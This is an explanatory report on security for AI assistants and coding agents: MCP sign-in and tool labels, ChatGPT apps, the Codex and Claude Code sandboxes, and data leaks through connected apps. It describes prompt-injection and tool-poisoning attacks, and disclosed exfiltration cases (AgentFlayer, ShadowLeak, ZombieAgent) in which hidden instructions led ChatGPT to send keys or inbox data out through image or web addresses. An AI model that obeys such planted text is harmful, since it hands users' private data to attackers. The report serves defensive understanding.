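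2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with a web address where its developer has published a description of it.
3. The client records which authorization server it is using and creates a one-time secret. It opens the sign-in page in the user's browser and sends along a value derived from the secret and the address of the calendar server.
4. The user signs in and approves the scopes. The browser returns a short-lived code to the client, usually with the authorization server's identity.
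5. The client compares this identity with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code and the secret to the authorization server and receives an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The calendar server must check that the token is meant for it, and may not accept or pass on any other.

Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 can't exchange it without the secret. The rule in step 6 limits the damage if a server steals a token, because other MCP servers should refuse it.

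The check in step 5 became compulsory for clients in July 2026. It prevents an attack in which a client that uses several authorization servers sends a code from an honest server to a malicious one. Authorization servers "should" send their identity but don't yet have to. If a server neither sends it nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check.

The July revision also deprecated the older way of identifying a client in step 2, where the client registers automatically with each authorization server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification had already recommended published descriptions in November 2025. Old registrations still work, and OpenAI still recommended automatic registration for custom servers in June 2026.

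The server largely determines which scopes the client requests. If the refusal in step 1 names no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic functions need, but a careless developer can add many more. A well-designed calendar server would first request only permission to read events. When the user wanted to create an event, the server would refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the client could ask the user for the wider permission.

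### Labels that describe a tool's behaviour

OAuth scopes limit what a server can do in an account, but the host can't tell from them which tool calls need the user's approval. In March 2025, MCP added tool annotations, labels in which the server describes how a tool behaves. The table is based on a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026).

| Label | What it declares | Assumption if it is missing | What a host might do |
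|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | It can change something | Skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change can destroy something, as opposed to adding to it | It can destroy something | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether the same call can safely be repeated | Repeating it is unsafe | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties | It does | Treat its results as untrusted |

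A host that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as able to delete data and contact outside parties. Many servers leave their tools unlabelled, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The server writes its own tool labels, and nothing in MCP compares them with the server's code, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files. When the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who took part in the same discussion, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The resulting specification calls every label a hint and requires hosts to distrust it unless they trust the server.

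OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* states that ChatGPT respects a tool's read-only label when the server provides one, and treats tools without the label as write actions, which require confirmation by default. A false read-only label on a custom server could therefore remove the default confirmation prompt from a harmful tool, unless another of OpenAI's checks catches it.

Even honest developers can disagree about what a label means. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* told them to mark a tool as open-world if it could affect public or external systems. The label now also covers tools that only read from the public internet, such as web search, which is a clear improvement because web pages can carry prompt injections. But the guide lets developers mark a tool as closed if it is limited to a private account. A mailbox could qualify, although anyone who knows the address can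 email a prompt injection to it.

A label also describes only one tool, but searching a mailbox is much riskier if the assistant can read web pages and send messages too. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". The email theft he described in 2023 had all three across two plugins. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity that could help a host detect such combinations, but the proposal was still a draft in March 2026.

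The maintainers recommend using the existing labels for prompts and warnings, but network controls or sandboxes where a guarantee is needed. They reported that no MCP host they knew of showed the labels in its approval prompts.

### From the API to a public app directory

OpenAI first offered MCP to programmers, adding support for remote MCP servers in May 2025 to its Responses API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. According to OpenAI, the API requires approval by default before it shares any data with a server. This default covers searches as well as write actions, since the wording of a search can reveal private information.

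Each approval request covers one call and shows the tool and its arguments. The request goes to the developer's application, which may ask the user or approve the call itself. Developers can also turn approval off for chosen tools or a whole server. OpenAI's example for reading a Google Calendar turns approval off, though the guide recommends keeping it on when sensitive data is involved.

Developers can also import only the tools they need from a server, so that the rest are never shown to the model. They must supply the access token with every request, because the API does not store it. Once the list of tools is in a conversation, the API does not fetch it again, which saves time and keeps later changes to the tool descriptions out of that conversation.

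ChatGPT users got narrower access in mid-2025. They could connect their own MCP servers to deep research, a feature that searches many sources and writes a report, but it could only read from those servers. A reply to edwinarbus in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to set up a remote MCP server* noted that the option was not yet available to Plus subscribers. Servers had to offer one tool for searching and another for fetching a document. The read-only limit ruled out deleting a file or sending an email, but a malicious server could still record the searches and return misleading text.

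OpenAI lifted the read-only restriction in September 2025 with developer mode, which let ChatGPT use any tool on a remote server, including tools with write access. OpenAI called the mode "powerful but dangerous" and warned of prompt injection, mistakes that destroy data and servers built to steal information. Users could inspect the full input and output of each call. They could also have ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, but OpenAI advised this only for applications that users trusted to make further changes without asking.

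OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT at its DevDay conference in October 2025. Each app combined an MCP server with an optional interface inside the conversation, such as a map for browsing flats. Developers could build apps with the new Apps SDK.

OpenAI began accepting public app submissions on 17 December 2025 and opened a directory where users could search for apps. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) lists what developers had to provide, including the server's connection details, testing guidelines and a privacy policy. Apps could request only the information they needed. When users connected an app, ChatGPT told them which types of data it might share with the developer. Reviewers checked each app before publication, but servers that a user or company connected privately did not need this review. The review process now covers plugins.

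### Who can connect a server now

ChatGPT users can now add a custom server on the Plugins page without first turning on developer mode. They enter the server's address, configure sign-in and tick a box to acknowledge a risk warning. ChatGPT then packages the server as a plugin and lists the tools it finds. OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* recommends testing requests that should not call a tool as well as ones that should.

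The table follows OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in late 2026.

| Plan | Who can connect a custom server | Tools available | Who can publish it to the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise and Edu | Admins, owners and members they authorise | Read and write | Admins and owners |
| Business | Admins and owners | Read and write | Admins and owners |
| Pro | The subscriber | Read only | Not applicable |
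| Plus | Not listed | Not listed | Not applicable |

OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about the last two rows. Its page on developer mode lists Plus and Pro among the eligible plans and describes full access to read and write tools. The help page is probably the better guide, because it describes the new process and states that Pro users have read-only access. Subscribers to either plan can check what their own account offers. On every plan, users can add servers only on the web.

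Enterprise and Edu admins can also limit a published server to certain groups and switch off individual tools. These settings don't carry over to Codex when it runs in a terminal or code editor, so a company that blocks a server in ChatGPT must restrict it separately there.

### App interfaces in a restricted frame

An app's interface is a small web page written by an outside developer. If ChatGPT displayed it as part of its own page, the code might read the rest of the conversation or act as the signed-in user. ChatGPT therefore runs it in a sandboxed iframe, a separate page embedded in its own. The Model Context Protocol project has since added such interfaces to the standard as an extension called MCP Apps (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

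The browser also enforces a content security policy, a list of domains that the page may use. Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* has separate lists for the domains the interface may exchange data with, load files from and embed pages from. The server declares these lists and the host enforces them. OpenAI requires public submissions to list the exact domains from which the interface fetches data.

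A developer of a holiday-cottage app posted a typical declaration of allowed domains in *View CSPs not sourced anymore for apps published in store*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The app's interface could load files from the company's MCP server, an image site and an OpenAI domain. It could exchange data with the same MCP server and two domains belonging to Mapbox, a map provider. If someone inserted hostile code into the interface, the browser should block it from sending data to any other domain. The list doesn't restrict what data the code could send to Mapbox.

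The frame also can't open the browser's pop-up dialogs or use its clipboard functions. It can't embed other pages by default. If an app is allowed to embed one, that page follows its own security policy, so the app's list does not limit where the page sends data. OpenAI tells developers to include such pages in their security review.

The interface can also send the model short messages that don't appear in the chat, for example to report which cottage the user selected. OpenAI treats these "whispers" as untrusted third-party input. They can't run a tool, but they can influence the model's next tool call, as an email can. None of these restrictions apply to the MCP server behind the interface.

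### Poisoned descriptions, broad permissions and insecure servers

A malicious server can put a prompt injection in a tool's description, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. The poisoned tool doesn't have to run, since its description may cause the model to misuse a legitimate tool. Approval prompts offer limited protection, because the user sees a call to a familiar tool and may never see the description that caused it.

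A server can also work as expected until people trust it, then change its descriptions. In company workspaces, ChatGPT saves a snapshot of a server's tools and inputs when an admin approves it, and later changes don't take effect until an admin reviews them. ChatGPT shows changes to existing tools side by side with the approved version and leaves new tools switched off. If the server changes in an incompatible way, calls can fail, and ChatGPT does not notify the admin. The snapshot also can't detect changes to a server's code that leave its descriptions the same.

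Some access tokens allow much more than the tool needs. OpenAI's older built-in Gmail connector offered tools only for searching and reading mail, but it required a scope that also permitted changes to the mailbox. Its Outlook connector did similar work with a read-only scope, so a thief could alter messages with a stolen Gmail token but not with a stolen Outlook one. OpenAI has dropped these API connectors for models released after 1 September 2026, and developers now use MCP servers instead, for which they still have to choose narrow scopes themselves.

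A developer's mistake can also make a server dangerous. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers using a general code analyser and a scanner designed for MCP. It found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers, and the MCP scanner found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of the servers it checked. Only three of the eight types of vulnerability it identified were also common in traditional software, so a company that relies on ordinary code scanning could miss the other five.

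These percentages describe published code and do not show how many people used the affected servers. Automated scanners also raise false alarms and miss problems, and a suspicious description may be badly worded rather than malicious. The study still shows that faulty servers were common enough that anyone who connected a few dozen servers could expect at least one to be faulty.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond to poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers used 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools to create 1,312 malicious test cases covering ten types of risk, then tested 20 models. Attacks on OpenAI's o1-mini succeeded 72.8% of the time. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they followed instructions better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

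Newer models resist other forms of prompt injection far better, so the 72.8% figure should not be applied to today's ChatGPT. The benchmark also tested models without OpenAI's screening or an admin's review. Its finding that a server can do harm through its description alone is more lasting, and makes it important to check that text before the model reads it.

### Servers that OpenAI does not vet

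OpenAI's June 2026 whitepaper on app security states that the company does not vet or certify custom MCP apps, including those with an interface. Whoever connects one must decide whether its operator is trustworthy. OpenAI lists several checks that still apply:

- It screens MCP prompts for violations of its policies.
- It blocks domains it knows to be malicious.
- It checks actions that can write.
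- It moderates tool calls, both as they happen and afterwards.
- It runs interfaces in a sandbox with restricted network access.

OpenAI can also disable an app it suspects is malicious. The whitepaper gives no figures for how many attacks these checks stop. Blocking known domains can't protect the first users of a new malicious server, and moderation after a call may come too late to keep data private.

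The confirmation rule seems to have loosened. According to the whitepaper, write actions on custom servers were designed to always require the user's confirmation. The newer help page says only that ChatGPT may ask for confirmation, depending on the app's permissions and the context, and may block especially risky actions outright. Admins who relied on the earlier rule may therefore need to check their current settings.

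OpenAI tells organisations to treat everything they send to a custom server as shared with an outside party. This applies even if a workspace is set to keep its data in a particular region, because the server's operator decides where to store the data it receives.

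## Sandboxes for local files and commands, 2025–2026

ChatGPT connects only to remote MCP servers, so a hostile server can't directly open files on the user's disk. But Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer as a desktop app, a terminal program or a code editor extension. The model runs in the cloud and writes commands, for example to run a test or rename a file, and Codex executes them locally. Without a sandbox, these commands could do anything the user can do, including deleting family photos or uploading a file of passwords.

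Codex works directly with the user's project and tools, so it runs commands on the machine that holds them and relies on the operating system to confine those commands. The 2023 code interpreter ran on OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published on 18 November 2026, explains why the company did not use a virtual machine or a container. Developers often customize their laptops for their work, and reproducing that setup in a container takes effort. Some tools also have to run on the laptop itself.

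### One script under three modes

Suppose a user asks Codex to check a project for outdated components. The model writes a script that reads the project, saves a report in the project's folder and contacts a website that lists the latest versions. The result depends on the sandbox mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes.

| Step | Read-only | Workspace-write | Danger-full-access |
|---|---|---|---|
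| Read the project | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Save the report in the project's folder | Needs approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contact the website | Needs approval | Needs approval, unless the user has turned on network access | Allowed |

In read-only mode, Codex may also ask before it runs the script. In workspace-write mode, the script can read the project and save the report, but it can't connect to the website. Codex can then ask the user for permission to go beyond the sandbox. The sandbox's normal limits don't apply to an approved exception, so the user should check the whole command, not only the website's name.

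A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex asks the user for approval. If a user chooses workspace-write mode and turns prompts off, the script still can't reach the website, and Codex has to do what it can without that access. The app's "Full access" option removes both the sandbox and the prompts by combining danger-full-access mode with a policy of never asking.

Codex chooses its starting mode based partly on whether mistakes are easy to reverse. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, where a program such as Git records earlier versions of the files, and read-only for other folders. It may also start in read-only mode until the user confirms that a folder is trustworthy.

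The model could also look up the latest versions with Codex's web search, which the command sandbox does not control. By default, this search uses an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. That reduces Codex's exposure to recently planted prompt injections, but a page in the index can still contain one.

### Protected folders and readable secrets

Even in workspace-write mode, some folders inside the project stay read-only. They include `.git`, which holds the project's history and can hold hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. A command that could change these folders might loosen its own restrictions for the next session or plant a script that later runs outside the sandbox. Saving a new version of the project in Git also writes to `.git`, so it needs an exception.

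Reading is much less restricted, and by default commands can read almost any file the user can. OpenAI chose this because many ordinary tasks would fail if compilers and other build tools could not read libraries and settings outside the project. The company acknowledges that commands may therefore be able to read sensitive files, such as settings files that contain API keys.

This makes the network restriction more important. If a prompt injection causes a script to read a key, the script may also be able to send the key to an outside server once the user has turned on network access.

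### Limits that pass to every child process

The script in the example might start Git or a package manager, a program that installs components from other developers. The package manager may then run installation scripts written by people the user has never heard of. A sandbox that covered only the first program would be easy to escape, because a command could start another program.

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, explains that the operating system starts each Codex command with reduced permissions, which every descendant process inherits. The operating system blocks any of these processes from writing outside the permitted folders, so Codex doesn't have to predict everything a command will do from its text.

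On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system, and generates rules that match the chosen mode. If Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command. Codex has used Seatbelt since OpenAI released the terminal version in April 2025, when Willison (2025) found that it used `sandbox-exec`, a little-known part of macOS that he called "grossly under-documented".

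In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux sandbox that used Landlock to restrict access to files and seccomp to block network connections. Landlock is a feature of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and seccomp filters the requests that a program can make to the kernel. OpenAI has since changed the sandbox to combine seccomp with bubblewrap, which gives each command its own restricted view of the file system. Codex still uses Landlock on some systems where the newer method doesn't work.

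Version 0.115 of Codex dropped support for the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which lets people run Linux programs on Windows, because the new sandbox could not run there. Its successor, WSL2, still works. The strength of the Linux sandbox depends on how the computer is set up, since some systems prevent ordinary programs from creating the isolated environments that bubblewrap needs. Codex warns users at startup if it detects this problem.

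### Why OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox

Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, when Codex had no working sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions. OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, an older documentation page, called Windows support experimental and recommended running Codex in WSL or a Docker container instead.

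Wiesen's team considered three tools already in Windows, including AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer offered strong isolation, but Microsoft designed it for apps whose access needs are known in advance, whereas Codex may run Git, Python and whatever else a task requires. Windows Sandbox could run almost any program in a disposable virtual machine, but the user's own project and tools would not be inside it. Windows Home also does not include Windows Sandbox.

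The remaining candidate was a system of integrity labels, which prevents less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. OpenAI could have run Codex's commands as less trusted and given the project folder a matching label so they could write to it. But that would have let every other less trusted program on the computer write to the project too.

The team's first prototype created an artificial identity just for the sandbox. Windows allowed a command to change a file only if both the user's account and this identity had permission. OpenAI let the identity write in the project folder but not change the protected folders `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. This worked well for files and didn't require an administrator's password.

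Its network restriction was much weaker. The prototype changed settings that common tools check before connecting to the internet, so that their connections would fail. A program could ignore those settings and connect directly, and Wiesen notes that many harmless programs would have done so too. He called the restriction "advisory" and considered it unsuitable as a defense against hostile code.

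The Windows firewall could block connections reliably, but its rules couldn't target only the sandboxed commands. The commands ran under the user's own account, so a rule for that account would also have cut off the user's browser. A rule for Python would have blocked every Python program on the computer.

OpenAI therefore had Codex create two additional Windows accounts, one for commands without network access and one for commands with it. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account. Commands still run with the restricted write permissions from the prototype, but no longer under the user's own account. A small separate program starts each command under the right account.

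Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's personal folder, so many ordinary commands would have failed under the new sandbox accounts. Because Codex's defaults depend on broad read access, OpenAI lifts this restriction during setup and gives the accounts permission to read the user's folder and several system folders.

InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reported on this design in June. Setting it up requires administrator rights, which people may not have on laptops their employers control. OpenAI recommends this version, which uses separate accounts, but still offers a fallback that doesn't require administrator rights and has weaker network isolation.

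### Rules for files and websites

The three modes are fairly coarse. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, of permission profiles that combine rules for files with rules for websites. The built-in profiles roughly match the three modes, and users can write their own.

A file rule permits reading, permits writing or denies both. More specific rules override broader ones, and if two rules cover the same path, the one that denies access applies. A user could let commands write throughout a project but deny access to files ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys. This would close part of the gap left by the broad reading permission.

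Such rules have limits on Linux and Windows, where Codex has to find the matching files before the sandbox starts. Users may need to set how many levels of folders it searches. If they set too few, a secrets file in a deeper folder would presumably remain readable.

Profiles also don't combine with the older sandbox modes. If an old setting is still active anywhere in the configuration, Codex follows it and ignores the user's default profile. A forgotten line in another file could therefore leave a user without the protection of their own rules. Users can test a command under a particular profile with `codex sandbox`, which runs it inside the sandbox.

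Codex can limit access to websites with a network proxy, a program on the user's computer that checks each connection's destination before passing it on. In the earlier example, the user could allow only the website that lists component versions. The proxy would forward the script's request to that site. A request to any other site would fail, whether it came from the script or from a program the script had started.

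The proxy doesn't turn on network access and has no effect without it. If access is on and the proxy is off, commands can connect anywhere, so users who want to allow only one website need to turn on both. An entry that blocks a site takes priority over one that allows it.

By default, the proxy also blocks addresses on the user's own computer and private network. Otherwise, a command with permission to use the internet might reach a local database or the controls of an office printer. Codex checks which address a website's name points to before connecting, because an attacker can register an ordinary name that points to a private address.

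That check reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because the owner of a domain name can change its address between the check and the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI advises organisations that expect such attacks to also restrict traffic at a lower level of the network. The proxy also can't determine whether an allowed site is trustworthy. If the site accepts uploads, a command may be able to send it the user's files.

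### Settings that employees can't change

An individual can switch off the Codex sandbox at any time. In companies, administrators can set what OpenAI calls "requirements", which users can't override. These apply to the desktop app, the terminal program and the editor extension.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, gives examples from the company's own configuration. These settings limit Codex to read-only and workspace-write modes, so employees can't choose full access. Web search can use only OpenAI's index. The network rules allow expected destinations, block a public text-sharing site and require approval for unfamiliar domains. These rules don't turn on network access where the sandbox keeps it off.

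OpenAI also lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as one that displays proposed changes on GitHub. Rules can also block dangerous commands or require approval for them. With automated approval review, another model can approve some requests that cross the sandbox boundary. An exception for one command is narrower than full access, but its safety depends on whether the person who wrote the rule understood everything the command can do.

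Administrators can collect logs of requests, approvals, tool results and blocked connections, though logging to a company's own systems is off by default. At OpenAI, an AI system compares these logs with security alerts to help staff distinguish attacks from normal behaviour and honest mistakes. Blocking network access in the terminal version of Codex prevents leaks, but it also stops Codex from sending logs to an outside collector, so the security team may have less information.

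Agents that work for long periods need more than a sandbox, partly because nobody may be available to answer an approval prompt. For persistent agents like OpenClaw, OpenAI combines the Codex sandbox with monitoring, automated approval review, a separate identity for agents, and trusted services that manage them. A separate identity could help the company trace an action to an agent and withdraw that agent's access without locking out an employee.

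### Local MCP servers need their own sandbox

OpenAI's permission profiles for Codex apply to sandboxed commands, while MCP servers, apps and browser tools have separate controls. If a developer adds a local MCP server to Codex so that the model can search a folder of notes, the sandbox does not cover that server, even though it runs on the same computer.

The difference comes from how each program starts. A command that the model writes starts inside the sandbox, and its child processes inherit the limits. A local MCP server is usually a separate program that the host starts from its settings, and it handles the model's later requests with the permissions it received at startup. Turning off network access for commands therefore doesn't turn it off for the notes server.

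Codex requires approval when a tool's own labels mark an action as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only, which is a sensible way to resolve the contradiction. However, the approval covers only the call to the server, so it would not stop a malicious server from copying other files in the background.

Users can run such a server in a sandbox themselves. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026), the Japanese edition of OpenAI's November article, includes an MCP server as an example of what to run with the `codex sandbox` command. For the notes server, a suitable profile might allow access to the notes folder, read-only, but block the user's other personal files and the network. A server that connects to an online service would need network access.

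The new plugins make this distinction harder to see because one package can contain both skills and tool servers. If Codex runs a skill's script as a local command, the sandbox confines it, but a local server from the same plugin would need separate confinement. A user who installs one plugin may therefore be running two pieces of the developer's software under very different limits.

### Claude Code's sandbox and defaults

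Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar sandbox that is off by default. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains how to turn it on. The table compares this sandbox with Codex's in workspace-write mode.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
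| What commands can read | Almost anything the user can | Most of the computer, including common credential files |
| Network access | Off | Through a proxy whose list of allowed domains starts empty |
| Native Windows | Sandbox available | No sandbox |
| Local MCP servers | Outside the command sandbox | Outside, with the user's full access |

The entries for Claude Code's files and network apply only after the user turns on the sandbox. Until then, Claude Code's protection depends mostly on permission rules and prompts. With the sandbox on, users can keep the normal prompts or let sandboxed commands run without them. Codex's default is closer to the second option. It lets routine commands run inside its sandbox and asks the user when a command needs to go outside it.

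The sandboxes also differ in what they cover. Claude Code's applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to its built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a secrets file, Claude's reading tool may still open it unless the user also adds a permission rule for that tool. Likewise, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit Claude's tool for fetching pages.

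Sandboxed commands in Claude Code also inherit environment variables, the settings programs pass to one another, which often contain access keys. Users can configure the sandbox to protect these credentials. They can also exclude certain commands from the sandbox, and Claude can ask to rerun a failed command outside it. These exceptions help with tools that break inside the sandbox, but they make it harder to know what is confined.

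Codex's defaults are safer than Claude Code's for most users, because Codex provides a sandbox even to people who never open the settings. The difference is greatest on Windows, where Claude Code users have to install WSL2 to get a sandbox. A carefully configured Claude Code can still be safer than Codex in full-access mode.

### When the sandbox doesn't start

Anthropic publishes the software behind its sandbox, and other companies use it. GitLab, which hosts software projects, uses it to confine automated coding jobs on its Duo Agent Platform, and made this sandbox generally available in version 18.8. According to GitLab's documentation, if the sandbox can't start, for example because the job lacks the necessary system permissions, the job runs without it.

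In that case, the limits on files and websites disappear. GitLab puts a warning in the job's log, but users may have no reason to read it if the job finishes successfully. Version 19.6 added a setting that stops jobs when the sandbox is unavailable. Administrators have to turn it on, and individual projects can't override it. Even then, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container images, because the images can include their own copy of the sandbox program.

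Codex is stricter in comparable cases and refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce a particular combination of rules. This is more annoying for the user, but it makes the problem visible, whereas a job that runs without its sandbox looks the same as a protected one until something goes wrong.

A container's own restrictions may also prevent the Codex sandbox from starting. OpenAI then advises relying on the container for isolation and running Codex with full access inside it. This protects the rest of the computer, but a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI recommends this setup only for projects the user trusts.

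### The Messages plugin and Full Disk Access

In August 2026, OpenAI offered a plugin that lets ChatGPT's Mac app search, summarise, write and send messages in Apple's Messages. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's New Apple Messages Feature On Mac Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, reports that users have to give ChatGPT Full Disk Access in the Mac's settings, as well as access to their contacts and permission to control other apps.

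Full Disk Access gives the ChatGPT app much more access than it needs for a task such as summarizing last week's messages from a user's sister. The permission also covers protected data from other apps, such as Mail and Safari. It applies to the ChatGPT app as a whole, and macOS can't limit it to one conversation. Removing the plugin may not remove the permission, so users who no longer need it may have to turn it off in their system settings.

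The plugin uses standard Mac tools for automating apps and doesn't bypass Apple's security. Users have to approve each permission separately. They also have to start a session in Codex or in ChatGPT Work, the mode for longer tasks, because the plugin doesn't work in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. These steps make accidental installation unlikely, but they don't narrow the permissions users grant.

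Full Disk Access for the ChatGPT app could also affect the Codex sandbox. OpenAI states that the sandbox allows broad read access, subject to the user's existing operating-system permissions. macOS normally prevents an app from reading another app's protected data. If commands from a Codex session inherit the ChatGPT app's Full Disk Access, they could read far more than before, even if the user changed no Codex settings. A profile that denies access to the relevant folders would reduce this risk.

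### What a working sandbox still allows

The sandbox can confine a mistake to the project, but the project may contain the most valuable files on the computer. Permission to write includes permission to rename and delete, so if the model misunderstands a request to clean up old files, it can delete new ones without breaking the sandbox's rules. Since `.git` stays read-only by default, the user can usually recover versions already saved there. Work not yet saved to Git isn't protected this way, so OpenAI advises users to save versions often and to start from a clean state.

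A sandboxed command can also change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of a code formatter installed inside the project. A command could alter the formatter, and the user's editor might then run the altered copy the next time the user saved a file. Git often ignores folders of installed components, so the change might not appear in its list of modified files. Protecting `.git` and `.codex` prevents such changes in those two folders, but a large project can have many other files that are run later, including build scripts and files shared with colleagues.

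For these cases, OpenAI relies on training the model not to misuse its access. This is a reasonable additional layer, but it depends on the model's behaviour, whereas the operating system enforces file rules regardless of what the model has read.

Users who want tighter limits can also move the commands off their normal system. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or a third agent, Pi, in a separate Linux environment. Commands there can reach only the folders and websites the user chooses. This would keep a password file elsewhere on the laptop out of reach, which neither Codex nor Claude Code does by default. But the user has to reproduce the necessary tools inside that environment, and programs that run only on macOS won't work there. OpenAI kept Codex on the user's own system to avoid the work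 of reproducing tools.

Data that commands read can leave the computer even when their network access is turned off. The model runs in the cloud, so when a command prints a file's contents for it, Codex sends that text to OpenAI. If the file contains a key, the model could include the key in a call to an MCP server or a connected app, and the sandbox would not inspect that call.

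## Data leaks through connected apps and limits on outgoing traffic, 2025–2026

Connected apps give ChatGPT access to private data that a sandbox on the user's own computer can't protect. If a user connects Google Drive, for example, ChatGPT can search the user's contracts, payroll files and notes, and the search runs from OpenAI's servers. To steal one of those files, an attacker has to get instructions to the model and then get the file's contents out. It is very hard to keep an attacker's instructions from reaching the model, so several of OpenAI's controls restrict how data can leave.

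### Sources and sinks in a connected file store

OpenAI says an attacker needs both a "source" of hostile text and a "sink", meaning a capability to misuse. Most attacks that OpenAI sees on ChatGPT try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party. In those attacks, the sink is the channel that carries the data out.

Suppose a user has connected Google Drive and asks ChatGPT to summarise a supplier's proposal that contains hidden instructions. The proposal is the source, and the private data is in Drive. The sink could be a web address that ChatGPT opens, an image it loads or a file it shares with someone outside the company. Without a sink, the instructions may still spoil the summary, but the attacker doesn't receive the files.

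Removing the source is difficult because the user wants ChatGPT to read the proposal. Disconnecting Drive would prevent the leak, but it would stop ChatGPT from comparing the proposal with earlier contracts. Drive can also be a source if outsiders can share a hostile file with the user, or a sink if ChatGPT can share the user's files with outsiders.

OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI likewise expects some attacks to fool the model. It reports that safety training stops most of the attacks it knows of, and it uses other controls to limit the damage from the rest.

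### Five leaks that researchers demonstrated

Security companies have repeatedly found channels that OpenAI had left open. The table compares five of their disclosures.

| Disclosure | Source | Way out | What the user did | Known victims | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer, 2025 | An uploaded document | An image that ChatGPT loaded automatically | Uploaded the file and asked for a summary | None reported | Strengthened its address check around August 2025 |
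| ShadowLeak, 2025 | An email | A web address that deep research opened | Asked for research on the inbox | None seen by the finder | Stopped ChatGPT from adding data to addresses |
| ZombieAgent, 2025 | An email | Web addresses that ChatGPT opened | Asked for help with Gmail | None named | Fixed the flaw in mid-December |
| Code sandbox flaw, 2026 | A malicious prompt or custom GPT | A hidden connection to the internet | Used the prompt or the GPT | No evidence of any | Fixed the flaw on 20 February |
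| Shared service flaw, 2026 | A malicious prompt, shared chat or custom GPT | An internal service that different users' sandboxes could reach | Sent an ordinary message | Not stated | Retired the service |

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on connectors, as OpenAI then called many of its apps. In the demonstration, a document led ChatGPT to search the user's Google Drive for API keys, which give programs access to online services. ChatGPT then put the keys into the address of an image, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. Rehberger had reported this way of leaking data to OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI had since added a check on image addresses. It blocked the researchers' first attempt, but they found another address that passed.

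A summary of Zenity's *AgentFlayer* research describes the ChatGPT work as an attack simulation. OpenAI names AgentFlayer in its June 2026 whitepaper on app security and says that monitors and tools "can" mitigate such prompts, which is a weaker claim than saying it has closed every route of this kind.

ShadowLeak was a flaw that let an email make deep research, ChatGPT's report-writing feature, send personal details from a Gmail inbox to an outside address. The security firm Radware discovered it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer would have seen nothing unusual on its network. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. The researchers warned that the technique could also work through other connected services,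 including Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint.

The email in that attack closely resembles the example of a hostile email that OpenAI later published. Both posed as routine messages about a company restructuring and presented the attacker's server as a compliance system.

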